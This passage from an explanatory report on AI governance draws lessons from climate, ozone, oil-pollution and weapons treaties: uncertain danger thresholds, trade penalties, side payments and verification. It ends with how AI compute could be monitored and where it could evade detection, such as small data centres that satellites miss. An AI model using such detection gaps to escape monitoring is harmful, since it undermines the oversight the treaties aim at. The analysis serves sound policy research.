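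Not knowing the danger threshold can lead a developer to keep going despite the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each point of progress on a capability test is worth 15 to a developer, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. If the developer knows that models become catastrophic at 150 points, it stops at 149. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from just above 100 to 200, the step from 100 to 101 carries a 1 per cent risk, or an expected loss of 10, so the developer takes it. Each safe step makes the next one riskier, because fewer possible thresholds remain. The developer stops at about 133 points, after running a one-in-three risk of catastrophe.

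If nine other parties would also lose 1,000 each, the first step gains the developer 15 but creates an expected total loss of 100 across all ten, so they would never take it if they decided together. The developer and the group would choose the same stopping point if the threshold were known, but uncertainty makes their choices very different, even without a rival to give the developer a reason to hurry.

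The uncertainty about AI is also deeper than in the games, where players knew the threshold's range and that every value in it was equally likely. There are no agreed odds for AI. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024), some studies found that groups do worse when they do not know the odds, and others found no significant difference.

Research could narrow the range, but someone has to pay for it. Fernández Domingos and colleagues, who name AI as a possible application of their computer model, find that buying information about the threshold benefits an individual only if it costs much less than contributing. If buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation takes hold at lower levels of risk. False information makes groups fail more often, especially when it comes from well-connected sources. Developers are such sources, and some have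 an interest in playing down the danger. These findings favour public funding for research on dangerous capabilities, with results that all developers can see.

### Whether an arbitrary line could serve

Governments could agree on a line without claiming that it marks the true threshold. Everyone would at least know what counts as a violation. One of the interviewed researchers described red lines as the crudest possible form of supervision but the most trustworthy.

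The chip game shows that such a line could be useful even if it is not in exactly the right place. Suppose the threshold is anywhere from 100 to 200, and the players agree to give 150 chips because it is a round number in the middle. If they all keep to the agreement, each can expect €25. This is less than the €30 they would get by giving 200, but much more than the €16 they would get by giving nothing.

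Nothing happens when someone crosses an agreed threshold. A player who gives nothing while the others keep to the agreement can expect €28, so the agreement breaks down. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to determine the threshold because one chosen by politicians would not be credible. Countries agreed on a temperature limit but then pledged less than was needed to stay within it.

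An arbitrary line therefore needs an artificial penalty to replace the natural one. Barrett jokes that a "Doomsday Machine" programmed to cause a catastrophe at a chosen level of greenhouse gases would solve the problem. A much smaller penalty would be enough. In the chip game, a fine of €1 for every chip short of 15 would make giving 15 the best choice whatever the others did.

Competitors could also impose the penalty themselves by racing whenever a rival races ahead, as the firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They could use an agreed limit to decide when to respond, even if it was not exactly where danger begins. This works only if they can detect a violation in time and no competitor can win the race for good.

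People in the experiments tended to aim for the middle of the range, so negotiators who want safety would have to choose the cautious end deliberately. But a stricter line costs more to keep, and over a third of the groups facing an expensive threshold failed even though they knew exactly where it was. For AI, a cautious line would probably require developers to give up models that would have turned out to be harmless, and each developer would know this. The penalty would have to outweigh the profit from those models as well as the advantage of getting ahead. For climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that do not depend on a threshold, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty.

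## How trade restrictions and payments brought countries into treaties

No government can force another to join a treaty, so a treaty that requires its members to give something up must offer them enough in return to make joining worthwhile. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works out how many countries will join if the only thing they gain is one another's restraint.

### A treaty with three members

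Suppose each of 100 countries can cut its pollution by one unit. Making the cut costs a country 2.5 and gives each of the 100 countries, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country acting alone would lose 1.5, so it does nothing. If all 100 made the cut, each would gain 100 − 2.5 = 97.5.

Countries first decide whether to join a treaty, and the members then choose together whether to cut. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by cutting, so they would not cut. Three would each get 0.5, so they would. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting and the country that left would get nothing. Joining would give a fourth country an extra benefit of 1 at a cost of 2.5, so it stays outside and still gets a benefit of 3 from the members' cuts. The treaty therefore has three members, the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit.

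The countries could try to do better by agreeing that if anyone leaves, all the others will stop cutting. That threat would keep all 100 in the treaty if they believed it. But if one left, the other 99 would each get 96.5 by continuing to cut and nothing by stopping, so they would continue. In a treaty of three, the threat is believable because the two remaining members would prefer to stop.

More countries join when cuts are more expensive, but then the treaty has less to achieve.

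| Cost of a cut | Members | World's gain from the treaty | World's gain if all 100 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 292.5 | 9,750 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 2,524.5 | 4,950 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Barrett concludes that a treaty of this kind can include every country only when the total gain from cooperating is small.

Very few countries join the treaty in Barrett's model, even though it assumes that members always keep their word. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that treaties hardly need sanctions, because countries usually keep their promises. But international law obliges countries to honour the treaties they join and does not oblige them to join any. The harshest way members can punish a cheat is to stop their own cuts, which is also how they would respond if it left, so any threat strong enough to stop countries leaving will also stop them cheating.

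### A penalty for staying outside

Now suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider 0.05 per member, and members make their cuts whatever anyone else does. A country still saves 1.5 by staying out. With 10 members the penalty is only 0.5, so it stays out. With 30 members the penalty is 1.5 and the country is indifferent. With more than 30, it does better by joining. Once the other 99 countries are in, the penalty is 4.95.

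The penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with a tipping point at 30 members. Universal membership and no treaty are both equilibria, but no country wants to be among the first to join.

A minimum participation clause removes that risk by keeping the treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. Suppose the clause requires 40. If only 25 sign, none of them has to cut anything. If 40 sign, each is better off inside the treaty than outside it, and the other 60 want to join too.

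The clause is much less effective without a penalty to back it up. If a clause required all 100 countries to join and one refused, the other 99 would rather rewrite the clause than abandon the treaty, so no single signature would be decisive. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require. He takes this as a sign that the clauses usually help countries coordinate but do not by themselves deter free riding.

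### When outsiders hit back

Trade restrictions are useful penalties because a country can aim them at a specific partner. If one country raises its tariffs, its partner can respond by raising its own. But if a country punishes a free rider by no longer cutting its own pollution, it hurts every other country as well. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) study what happens when countries link trade to a public good through a treaty whose members contribute to the good and put tariffs on countries that do not.

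Outsiders have good reason to retaliate with tariffs of their own. Suppose that in the 100-country example each outsider's retaliation costs each member 0.05. Joining spares a country the members' tariffs but exposes it to the remaining outsiders' tariffs. It gains 1.5 on balance only if the members outnumber the other outsiders by 30, so the tipping point rises from 30 to about 65. A country that thinks the others are as likely to stay out as to join will stay out.

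Hagen and Schneider (2021) find a similar threshold in a model of climate policy. When sanctioned countries retaliate, trade sanctions make membership less attractive while the group is small and more attractive once it is large. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, find that even a complete embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how much countries differ.

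Barrett and Dannenberg tested linkage on German students in groups of five. A player who contributed gave up 5 tokens and earned 2 for every player, including themselves. In the linked game, contributors traded only with contributors and free riders only with free riders. Trade with each partner was worth 3 tokens in some groups and 1 in others. The higher value lowered the tipping point, which is the number of contributors needed before contributing earns a player more than free riding.

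Some groups had to play the linked game as soon as one member voted for it. Other groups needed three or four votes to play it, depending on the value of trade, and everyone who had voted for it then had to contribute. The second rule works like a minimum participation clause.

| Value of trade | Votes needed to link | Groups that tried linking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 19 of 20 | 15 coordinated very well, 4 failed |
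| 3 | 3 of 5, binding | 19 of 20 | almost all coordinated very well |
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 20 of 20 | fewer than half coordinated |
| 1 | 4 of 5, binding | about 15 of 20 | those that tried it coordinated |

The binding vote had the largest effect when trade was worth less. It discouraged some groups from trying, but those that tried were much more likely to succeed. Five students can reach a tipping point far more easily than a hundred governments, so the comparison between the rules is more informative than the success rates themselves.

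### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

The ozone treaty had both a penalty and a minimum participation clause. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* gave members one year from the treaty's start to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-members, and developed countries that did so had to count those exports towards their own consumption limits.

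Members also agreed to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to consider banning products made with them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that the second ban was impractical, because a cleaned circuit board contains no CFCs. By then, exporters had faced the threat of that ban for six years. When members added chemicals to the treaty, they usually extended the trade rules too, and the current version of UNEP's *Article 4* has a separate import ban for each group of chemicals.

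In State of the Planet (2019), Columbia University's climate magazine, Barrett calls the treaty a coordination agreement because countries outside it could not trade CFCs with members, a restriction that hurt more as membership grew. He adds that limits on consumption as well as production gave even countries with no CFC factories something to do.

The treaty was to take effect in January 1989 if at least 11 countries representing two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it, according to a UN record reproduced by Qanoon, an Omani legal database. By counting consumption, negotiators made sure that a sizable market would be closed to outsiders from the first day. Denmark ratified on 16 December 1988 and Finland a week later.

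The trade rules also dealt with leakage, in which a restricted activity moves to places that do not restrict it. Without these rules, a chemical company could have built a factory in a country outside the treaty and shipped CFCs back to its old customers.

### Time and money for developing countries

Developing countries had contributed little to the damage and wanted refrigerators. The treaty let them delay its limits by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year. The threshold was generous, since China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used around 330,000 tonnes a year and still qualified.

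China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol despite its trade restrictions. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of doing without ozone-depleting chemicals. If a refrigerator factory costs $10 million with CFCs and $12 million without them, the fund pays the $2 million difference. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

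Payments like these are called side payments. They give a particular country money or technology that makes joining worthwhile. In the 100-country example, a country loses 1.5 by making a cut, but the other countries together gain 99, so they could compensate it and still be much better off. They still have to agree on who pays, since each would prefer that the others did. The fund's members settled this by dividing most of the cost according to the scale that sets their UN dues.

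Nobody can say exactly how much the payments and the trade restrictions each contributed, because China and India faced both at once. The two also complement each other, since the restrictions discourage countries from holding out for larger payments, and the payments help poor countries pay to fix a problem that rich ones caused.

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade (Dugoua, 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). Apart from some illegal production of CFC-11 in the 2010s, countries have largely kept to the limits. According to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*, ozone is projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, which matches the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment.

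*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used the dates on which countries ratified the treaty to estimate how they influenced one another. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's summary, early members caused others to join because of the trade restriction. This influence is hard to separate from other pressures, since the science was also becoming more certain and substitutes were getting cheaper. Wagner's model allows for membership becoming more attractive over time, so the finding depends on how well the model captures that trend.

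### Was ozone an easy case?

The usual objection to using the Montreal Protocol as a model is that the problem was nearly solved without it. These estimates of American costs and benefits, which the US Environmental Protection Agency published in 1988, lend the objection some support. They are in 1985 dollars.

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| all members carry out the treaty | about $3.6 trillion | $21 billion |
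| the United States acts alone | about $1.4 trillion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the United States could expect a benefit more than 60 times the cost, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett thinks every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals whatever the others did. On his account, the treaty's main role was to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries that had not joined.

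The claim that substitutes for CFCs were already available is weaker. Companies could cut some CFC use cheaply by recycling the chemicals, wasting less or replacing spray cans with pumps, but refrigerators and air conditioners needed replacement chemicals. Chemists had known of likely substitutes for decades, but manufacturers did not know how to produce them cheaply on a large scale, whether they were toxic or how to adapt existing equipment. Some companies started researching substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, when they expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little prospect of regulation.

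Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. There were few before 1987, with no upward trend in patents, and many more afterwards. A comparison with other industrial chemicals suggests that the treaty increased patents by about 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent. A more cautious method, with a more closely matched comparison group, gives increases of 135 and 180 per cent.

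Patents rose gradually after the signing. They should have jumped immediately if the companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty created a market for them. Dugoua also found a similar rise for substitutes with no use in consumer products, which suggests that worried consumers were not responsible. Other events around that time may still have contributed, such as the confirmation in 1988 that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

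The producers' change of position fits this account. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, fought regulation for years before supporting international limits in 1986. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company that sells an expensive substitute loses sales to rivals that still sell the cheaper original, so DuPont had more to gain from a rule that bound every producer than from limiting only its own production.

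Dugoua attributes the treaty's success to modest but binding limits, which prompted the research that made stricter limits affordable. The 1987 treaty required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998, and in 1990 members agreed to a complete phase-out instead. In the treaty model, cheaper substitutes lower the tipping point. With a penalty of 0.05 per member, it falls from 30 members to 10 when the cost of a cut falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If the cost falls below 1, each country makes the cut for its own benefit, even without a treaty.

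Protecting the ozone layer was therefore easier than limiting climate change, but it was not easy at the outset. Governments agreed to limits that they expected industry could meet, before industry knew how to meet them.

### Kyoto and Paris

Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol copied much of the Montreal Protocol but left out the trade restrictions. It had a minimum participation clause: before it could take effect, 55 countries had to ratify it, including developed countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with about 36 per cent, announced in 2001 that it would not join. The treaty then could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17 per cent and did not ratify until late 2004.

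Kyoto's clause determined when the treaty would start, but meeting it did not create a tipping point after which other countries would want to join. When the treaty took effect in 2005, the United States was no worse off for being outside. The penalty for missing a target was also weak. A country had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 per cent added, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or leaving the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, gave notice in 2011 that it would leave.

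Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that stricter emission limits would not have made the Kyoto Protocol work, because a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. He also doubts that trade restrictions strong enough to do this would be credible or seem legitimate. Making almost anything uses fossil fuels, so a trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would stop most trade with non-members and badly hurt the members. He prefers to divide the problem into separate but linked agreements, each with a means of enforcement that suits it.

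The Paris Agreement instead lets each country choose its own target and imposes no penalty for missing it, so nearly every country was willing to join. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett says this doesn't solve free riding and that negotiators also needed a penalty like the Montreal Protocol's trade barrier.

The Paris Agreement shows that a large membership is poor evidence of a treaty's strength. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. The agreement does not penalise countries for leaving. It survived the departure because the other members' targets had never depended on American participation.

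### Climate clubs and the European border charge

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. Taxing all imports would mean members didn't have to work out how much carbon was emitted in making each product. In Nordhaus's simulations, the number of countries that join ranges from none to all, depending on the carbon price and the size of the tariff.

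Barrett and Dannenberg object that Nordhaus assumes outsiders have agreed beforehand not to retaliate. Such a promise is hard to believe from a country facing a new tariff. They also note that the simulations do not show whether countries would join a successful club whatever the others did or only if enough others joined first, which matters to whoever has to start one.

The European Union has a narrower measure, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026 it has applied a carbon charge to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers pay the charge by buying certificates, and under rules adopted in 2025 they start buying those for their 2026 imports in February 2027. The charge begins low and rises until 2034, as the EU withdraws free pollution allowances from its own producers.

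Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160 per tonne of steel. If the exporting country already charges its steelmakers the same carbon price, the importer owes nothing and the exporting government keeps the revenue, which gives exporting countries a reason to adopt a carbon price.

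The reason is fairly weak, though, because a country that sells a twentieth of its steel to Europe avoids the charge only on that twentieth. The European charge is better suited to preventing leakage than to punishing free riders, because it depends only on the carbon in a product, not on what the exporting country does about its other emissions.

### Market access as a penalty for unsafe AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an arrangement for AI similar to the Montreal Protocol. An international organisation would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose laws and enforcement met them. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell specialised AI chips to those countries. Each country would regulate its own developers, so the organisation would not have to inspect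 every company.

For a small country that hopes to attract AI companies with lax rules, this could work much as the Montreal Protocol did. A developer that moved there would lose its customers in certified countries, so the country would gain little from having lax rules. The penalty would grow with every country that joined, and a minimum participation clause based on share of the AI market would protect the first countries to sign.

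Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design it. Members of an AI treaty would face the same problem that led Montreal's members to give up on restricting trade in electronics made with CFCs but not containing them. Restricting direct access to a foreign model is more practical, although a published model can cross a border as a file. These trade restrictions would not affect a state that builds AI for its own military.

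Chips are a more promising target. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC produces most of those chips, so a handful of governments could cut off almost any country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. A country could escape Montreal's trade restrictions by joining the treaty, but China cannot escape the chip controls by adopting stricter safety rules. The controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to be careful, and they encourage it to build a chip industry that would make future restrictions less effective.

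In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should not accept any binding limits. They expect authoritarian states to cheat, and other countries to use American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. They also think that checking compliance would require access to models and data that no government or company would grant, and that the scarcity of computing power that makes AI controllable now is ending.

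A minimum participation clause partly addresses this concern, because a treaty that cannot take effect without China does not bind the United States alone. The clause does not help if China joins and then cheats in secret. McBride and Thierer's argument is strongest on this point, though China could raise the same concern about the United States.

### Sharing the benefits

Countries could also compensate one another for limiting AI development. A state that gave up its own advanced AI project might receive access to other members' models, computing power or a share of the profits. This would resemble the Multilateral Fund and could appeal to the many countries that want the technology but have little chance of leading its development.

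The Multilateral Fund pays project by project, so a country that stops receiving money can stop closing its factories. A state that gives up AI development, however, makes its sacrifice at the start, and most of its reward would come later from a leader that might no longer need its cooperation. Members could make the promise of that reward more believable by sharing access from the beginning or placing computing power on the territory of the states that hold back.

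Montreal's ten-year delay for developing countries would be harder to copy in an AI treaty. Those countries used few CFCs, so ten more years of growth in their use did limited damage. But if one advanced AI system can cause a catastrophe, an exempt country could cause it without breaking the treaty. An exemption would be safer if it covered only models well below the danger threshold.

### Whether a penalty could outweigh a decisive lead

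A trade penalty has to cost a state more than it expects to gain by racing. Suppose exclusion from members' markets costs it 5 per cent of its national income a year, and the race lasts five years. The total is a quarter of one year's income. If staying outside the treaty raises its chance of a decisive lead by 20 percentage points, the penalty is enough only if the state values that lead at less than 1.25 years' income. In general, joining pays if

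yearly penalty × years of racing > added chance of winning × value of winning

Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world would value winning at far more than 1.25 years' income. Doubling the trade penalty raises the limit to only 2.5 years' income. The winner might also be able to force the others to lift the restrictions, so it would not expect the penalty to last long.

Restrictions can deter defection more effectively if they also reduce the chance of winning. If a lack of chips means that defecting adds only 2 percentage points to a country's chance of winning, instead of 20, the same trade penalty is enough to deter it from pursuing a prize worth up to 12.5 years' income. The members could reduce the chance further by resuming their own development as soon as they detected a defector, as the firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. That would protect them from losing,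 but it would also restart the race they had joined the treaty to avoid.

A trade penalty is also easier to make large enough if leaders doubt that a lead in AI would bring domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it might not. If the advantage is only commercial, losing export markets can cancel it.

States with no realistic chance of winning the AI race gain little by staying outside a treaty, so even a modest trade penalty could outweigh that gain. Restricting market access could therefore bring most of the world into the treaty and leave developers with few places to move to. The United States and China would be harder to bring in because each has a large home market and might believe it can win, and neither would face much of a penalty unless the other helped impose it.

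## How technical standards and inspection made compliance visible

A penalty for breaking a treaty deters nobody if violations go unnoticed. Oil pollution from ships is a good test of what makes violations visible, because governments applied two kinds of rules to the same tankers at the same time. One kind limited what captains could discharge at sea, and the other specified the equipment that owners had to install.

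### Two rules for the same tankers

Until the 1950s, tankers that had delivered their cargo filled some tanks with seawater as ballast, washed out others, and pumped the oily mixture into the sea before reaching port. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995) estimates in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that about 0.4 per cent of a cargo clings to the tanks, or 400 tons on an average voyage. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, sets three limits on these discharges.

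| Limit | Who can detect a violation | Who can prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| no visible oil within 50 miles of a coast | air and naval patrols | the state that detects it |
| at most 60 litres of oil per mile farther out | air and naval patrols | the state where the ship is registered |
| at most 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity per voyage | inspectors where the ship next loads oil | either state |

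The 1/15,000 limit allows a ship that carries 100,000 tons to discharge less than 7 tons of oil instead of 400, so full compliance would have ended nearly all of this pollution. But patrols had to catch ships in the act, and could hardly measure litres per mile from the air. A tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly broken the 1/15,000 limit, but the officials best placed to notice worked for oil-exporting countries, which had little reason to delay a customer over pollution on other countries' beaches.

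The equipment rules covered segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater so that ballast never touches oil, and crude oil washing, which cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. By the early 1990s, well over 90 per cent of large tankers had the equipment the treaty required for ships of their age. Nobody could count discharge violations as precisely, because most happened out of sight.

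Cost does not explain the difference in compliance. Shipowners complied with the rule requiring segregated tanks, which added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage. They often broke the rule on handling waste, even though careful handling could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The saved oil may have been a weak incentive because it often belonged to the owner of the cargo, not to the independent company that ran the ship.

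The equipment was much easier to check. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had segregated tanks, and the port could detain a ship that lacked them. An idle tanker loses money every day, so detention was a more credible threat than prosecution in a distant court. Governments could also use the port inspectors they already had. A U.S. Coast Guard circular, for example, set out how its officers should board and examine American and foreign tankers.

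Above all, an owner could not easily build an illegal tanker, because that would have required help from a shipyard, a classification society (a private body that certifies a ship's construction) and an insurer, which would want to see the certificates. A captain could discharge oil on any empty stretch of sea without their help.

Shipping states reasonably objected that the discharge limits could protect the sea just as well as the equipment rules for less money. Equipment also helps only to the extent that it makes the right conduct automatic. Segregated tanks do this by design, but a crew still has to carry out crude oil washing properly.

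### Why each country that adopts a standard helps the next

Suppose ten countries import equal amounts of oil, and a tanker earns $1 million in profit over its life from each one it serves. Segregated tanks cost $5 million. If only three countries require them, an owner who avoids those countries loses $3 million but saves $5 million, so the owner doesn't install the tanks. The three countries then have fewer tankers to choose from and probably pay more for shipping.

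If six countries require the tanks, avoiding all six countries would cost $6 million, so owners install the tanks on every new ship. A seventh country can then adopt the standard at almost no cost, because the ships that serve it already comply. Adopting the standard is therefore a coordination game with a tipping point, and Barrett has used tanker design as an example of one. Discharge limits do not spread this way, because a captain who obeys them off one coast can still pump out oil near the next.

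A large importer can push other states past the tipping point. Mitchell's *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993) describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain to the United States, which cared much more about the environment and had much more power over other states. Shipping states accepted segregated tanks largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

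### How scientists caught a banned gas

The Montreal Protocol relies on countries to report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals. A ten-member committee reviews the reports and names countries that miss their targets, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). According to those reports, CFC production had ended by 2010. A country could have left illegal production out of its reports, but the gas would still have escaped into the air.

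Two scientific networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. According to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), its atmospheric concentration fell by 0.8 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2018.

This small slowdown in the decline implies a large source of emissions. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, so the amount in the atmosphere would fall by about 1.9 per cent a year without new emissions. A fall of 0.8 per cent means that emissions are replacing 1.1 per cent of the total each year, and a fall of 0.5 per cent means that they are replacing 1.4 per cent. The atmosphere holds roughly 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, so the extra 0.3 per cent is around 16,000 tonnes a year. The scientists who announced the discovery in 2018 used a fuller calculation and estimated 13,000 tonnes,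 give or take 5,000.

The gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Scientists used wind data to trace pollution plumes that reached two stations in eastern Asia back to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of two chemicals that factories use or produce when they make CFC-11 had risen in the same area, which suggested new production rather than leaks from old refrigerators and foam.

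| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

These estimates come from a factsheet by the American atmospheric agency NOAA (2021), and the world totals are uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes either way. Eastern China accounts for around 60 per cent of the increase. Nobody has identified the other sources, because few parts of the world have monitoring stations downwind.

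Atmospheric measurements could trace CFC-11 emissions to a province but not to a factory. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Traders told its investigators that most of the industry used CFC-11 because the banned gas was cheaper and worked better.

NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* recounts that China announced new inspections and enforcement after the treaty's members demanded action. Global emissions of the illegal gas fell by about a quarter within a year, and the timing suggests that exposure caused the drop. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide. Some of the gas is still trapped in foam and will leak out slowly.

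The treaty's members are still filling gaps in monitoring. In November 2025 they asked officials to keep evaluating possible new monitoring sites, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) adds that measured HFC emissions do not match what countries report, and that members disagreed sharply about how to respond.

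### Two weapons treaties, one with inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto over any action.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove anything, and they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's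 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the weapons' destruction and visit chemical plants. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at short notice, although none has done so. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in all.

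Undeclared weapons are a harder problem. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out further chemical attacks.

Inspection only partly explains why the chemical and biological weapons treaties have different records. Inspectors can count the tonnes of material in a chemical arsenal's bunkers, but a biological programme can regrow its stock from a frozen vial, in the same fermenters that make vaccines. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the system would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biological defences.

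### How much each side has to reveal

The American objection reflects a general problem. An inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but anything else it reveals may help a rival. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is a major reason arms control is rare. If catching a cheat would require more access than a state can safely grant, the two sides cannot reach an agreement even when both want one.

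Inspectors can sometimes avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy by measuring only one fact. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the closed canister. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors let a factory cover sensitive equipment and can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty.

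*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that nuclear inspectors rely on and any trained expert can check. No measurement of an AI model reliably shows in advance that it will cause harm, and researchers who study models' inner workings have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

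Secrecy matters more for AI than for missiles because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the whole product, which no one can get by looking at a missile. Most proposals for inspecting AI therefore start with the hardware and avoid the model itself.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

| Activity | What an outsider could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| making advanced chips | a few factories and their suppliers | smuggling after the sale |
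| running a large data centre | cooling equipment and electricity use | deliberate concealment |
| a large training run at a known site | power use, network traffic and records | telling it apart from permitted work |
| a small training run | very little | too many possible sites |
| inventing a better algorithm | staff, code and experiments | an idea needs no factory |
| using a model internally | records and staff testimony | it runs on the same chips as permitted work |

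In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. They divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden. The proposals cover monitored chips most fully, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Their reasoning depends on how the visible signs become less noticeable as a site gets smaller. They measure size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The table also shows how long each site would take to complete a training run if its chips worked at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

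| H100 equivalents | Power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations | What a satellite would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | unusually large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | chillers like those on a hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Size matters for enforcement because the four proposals that limit training runs set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors could enforce the highest limit by watching large sites, but to enforce the lowest they would have to find sites with 1,000 chips or fewer.

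These sizes also assume no concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents in a state that hides its data centres.

### Following the chips or the electricity

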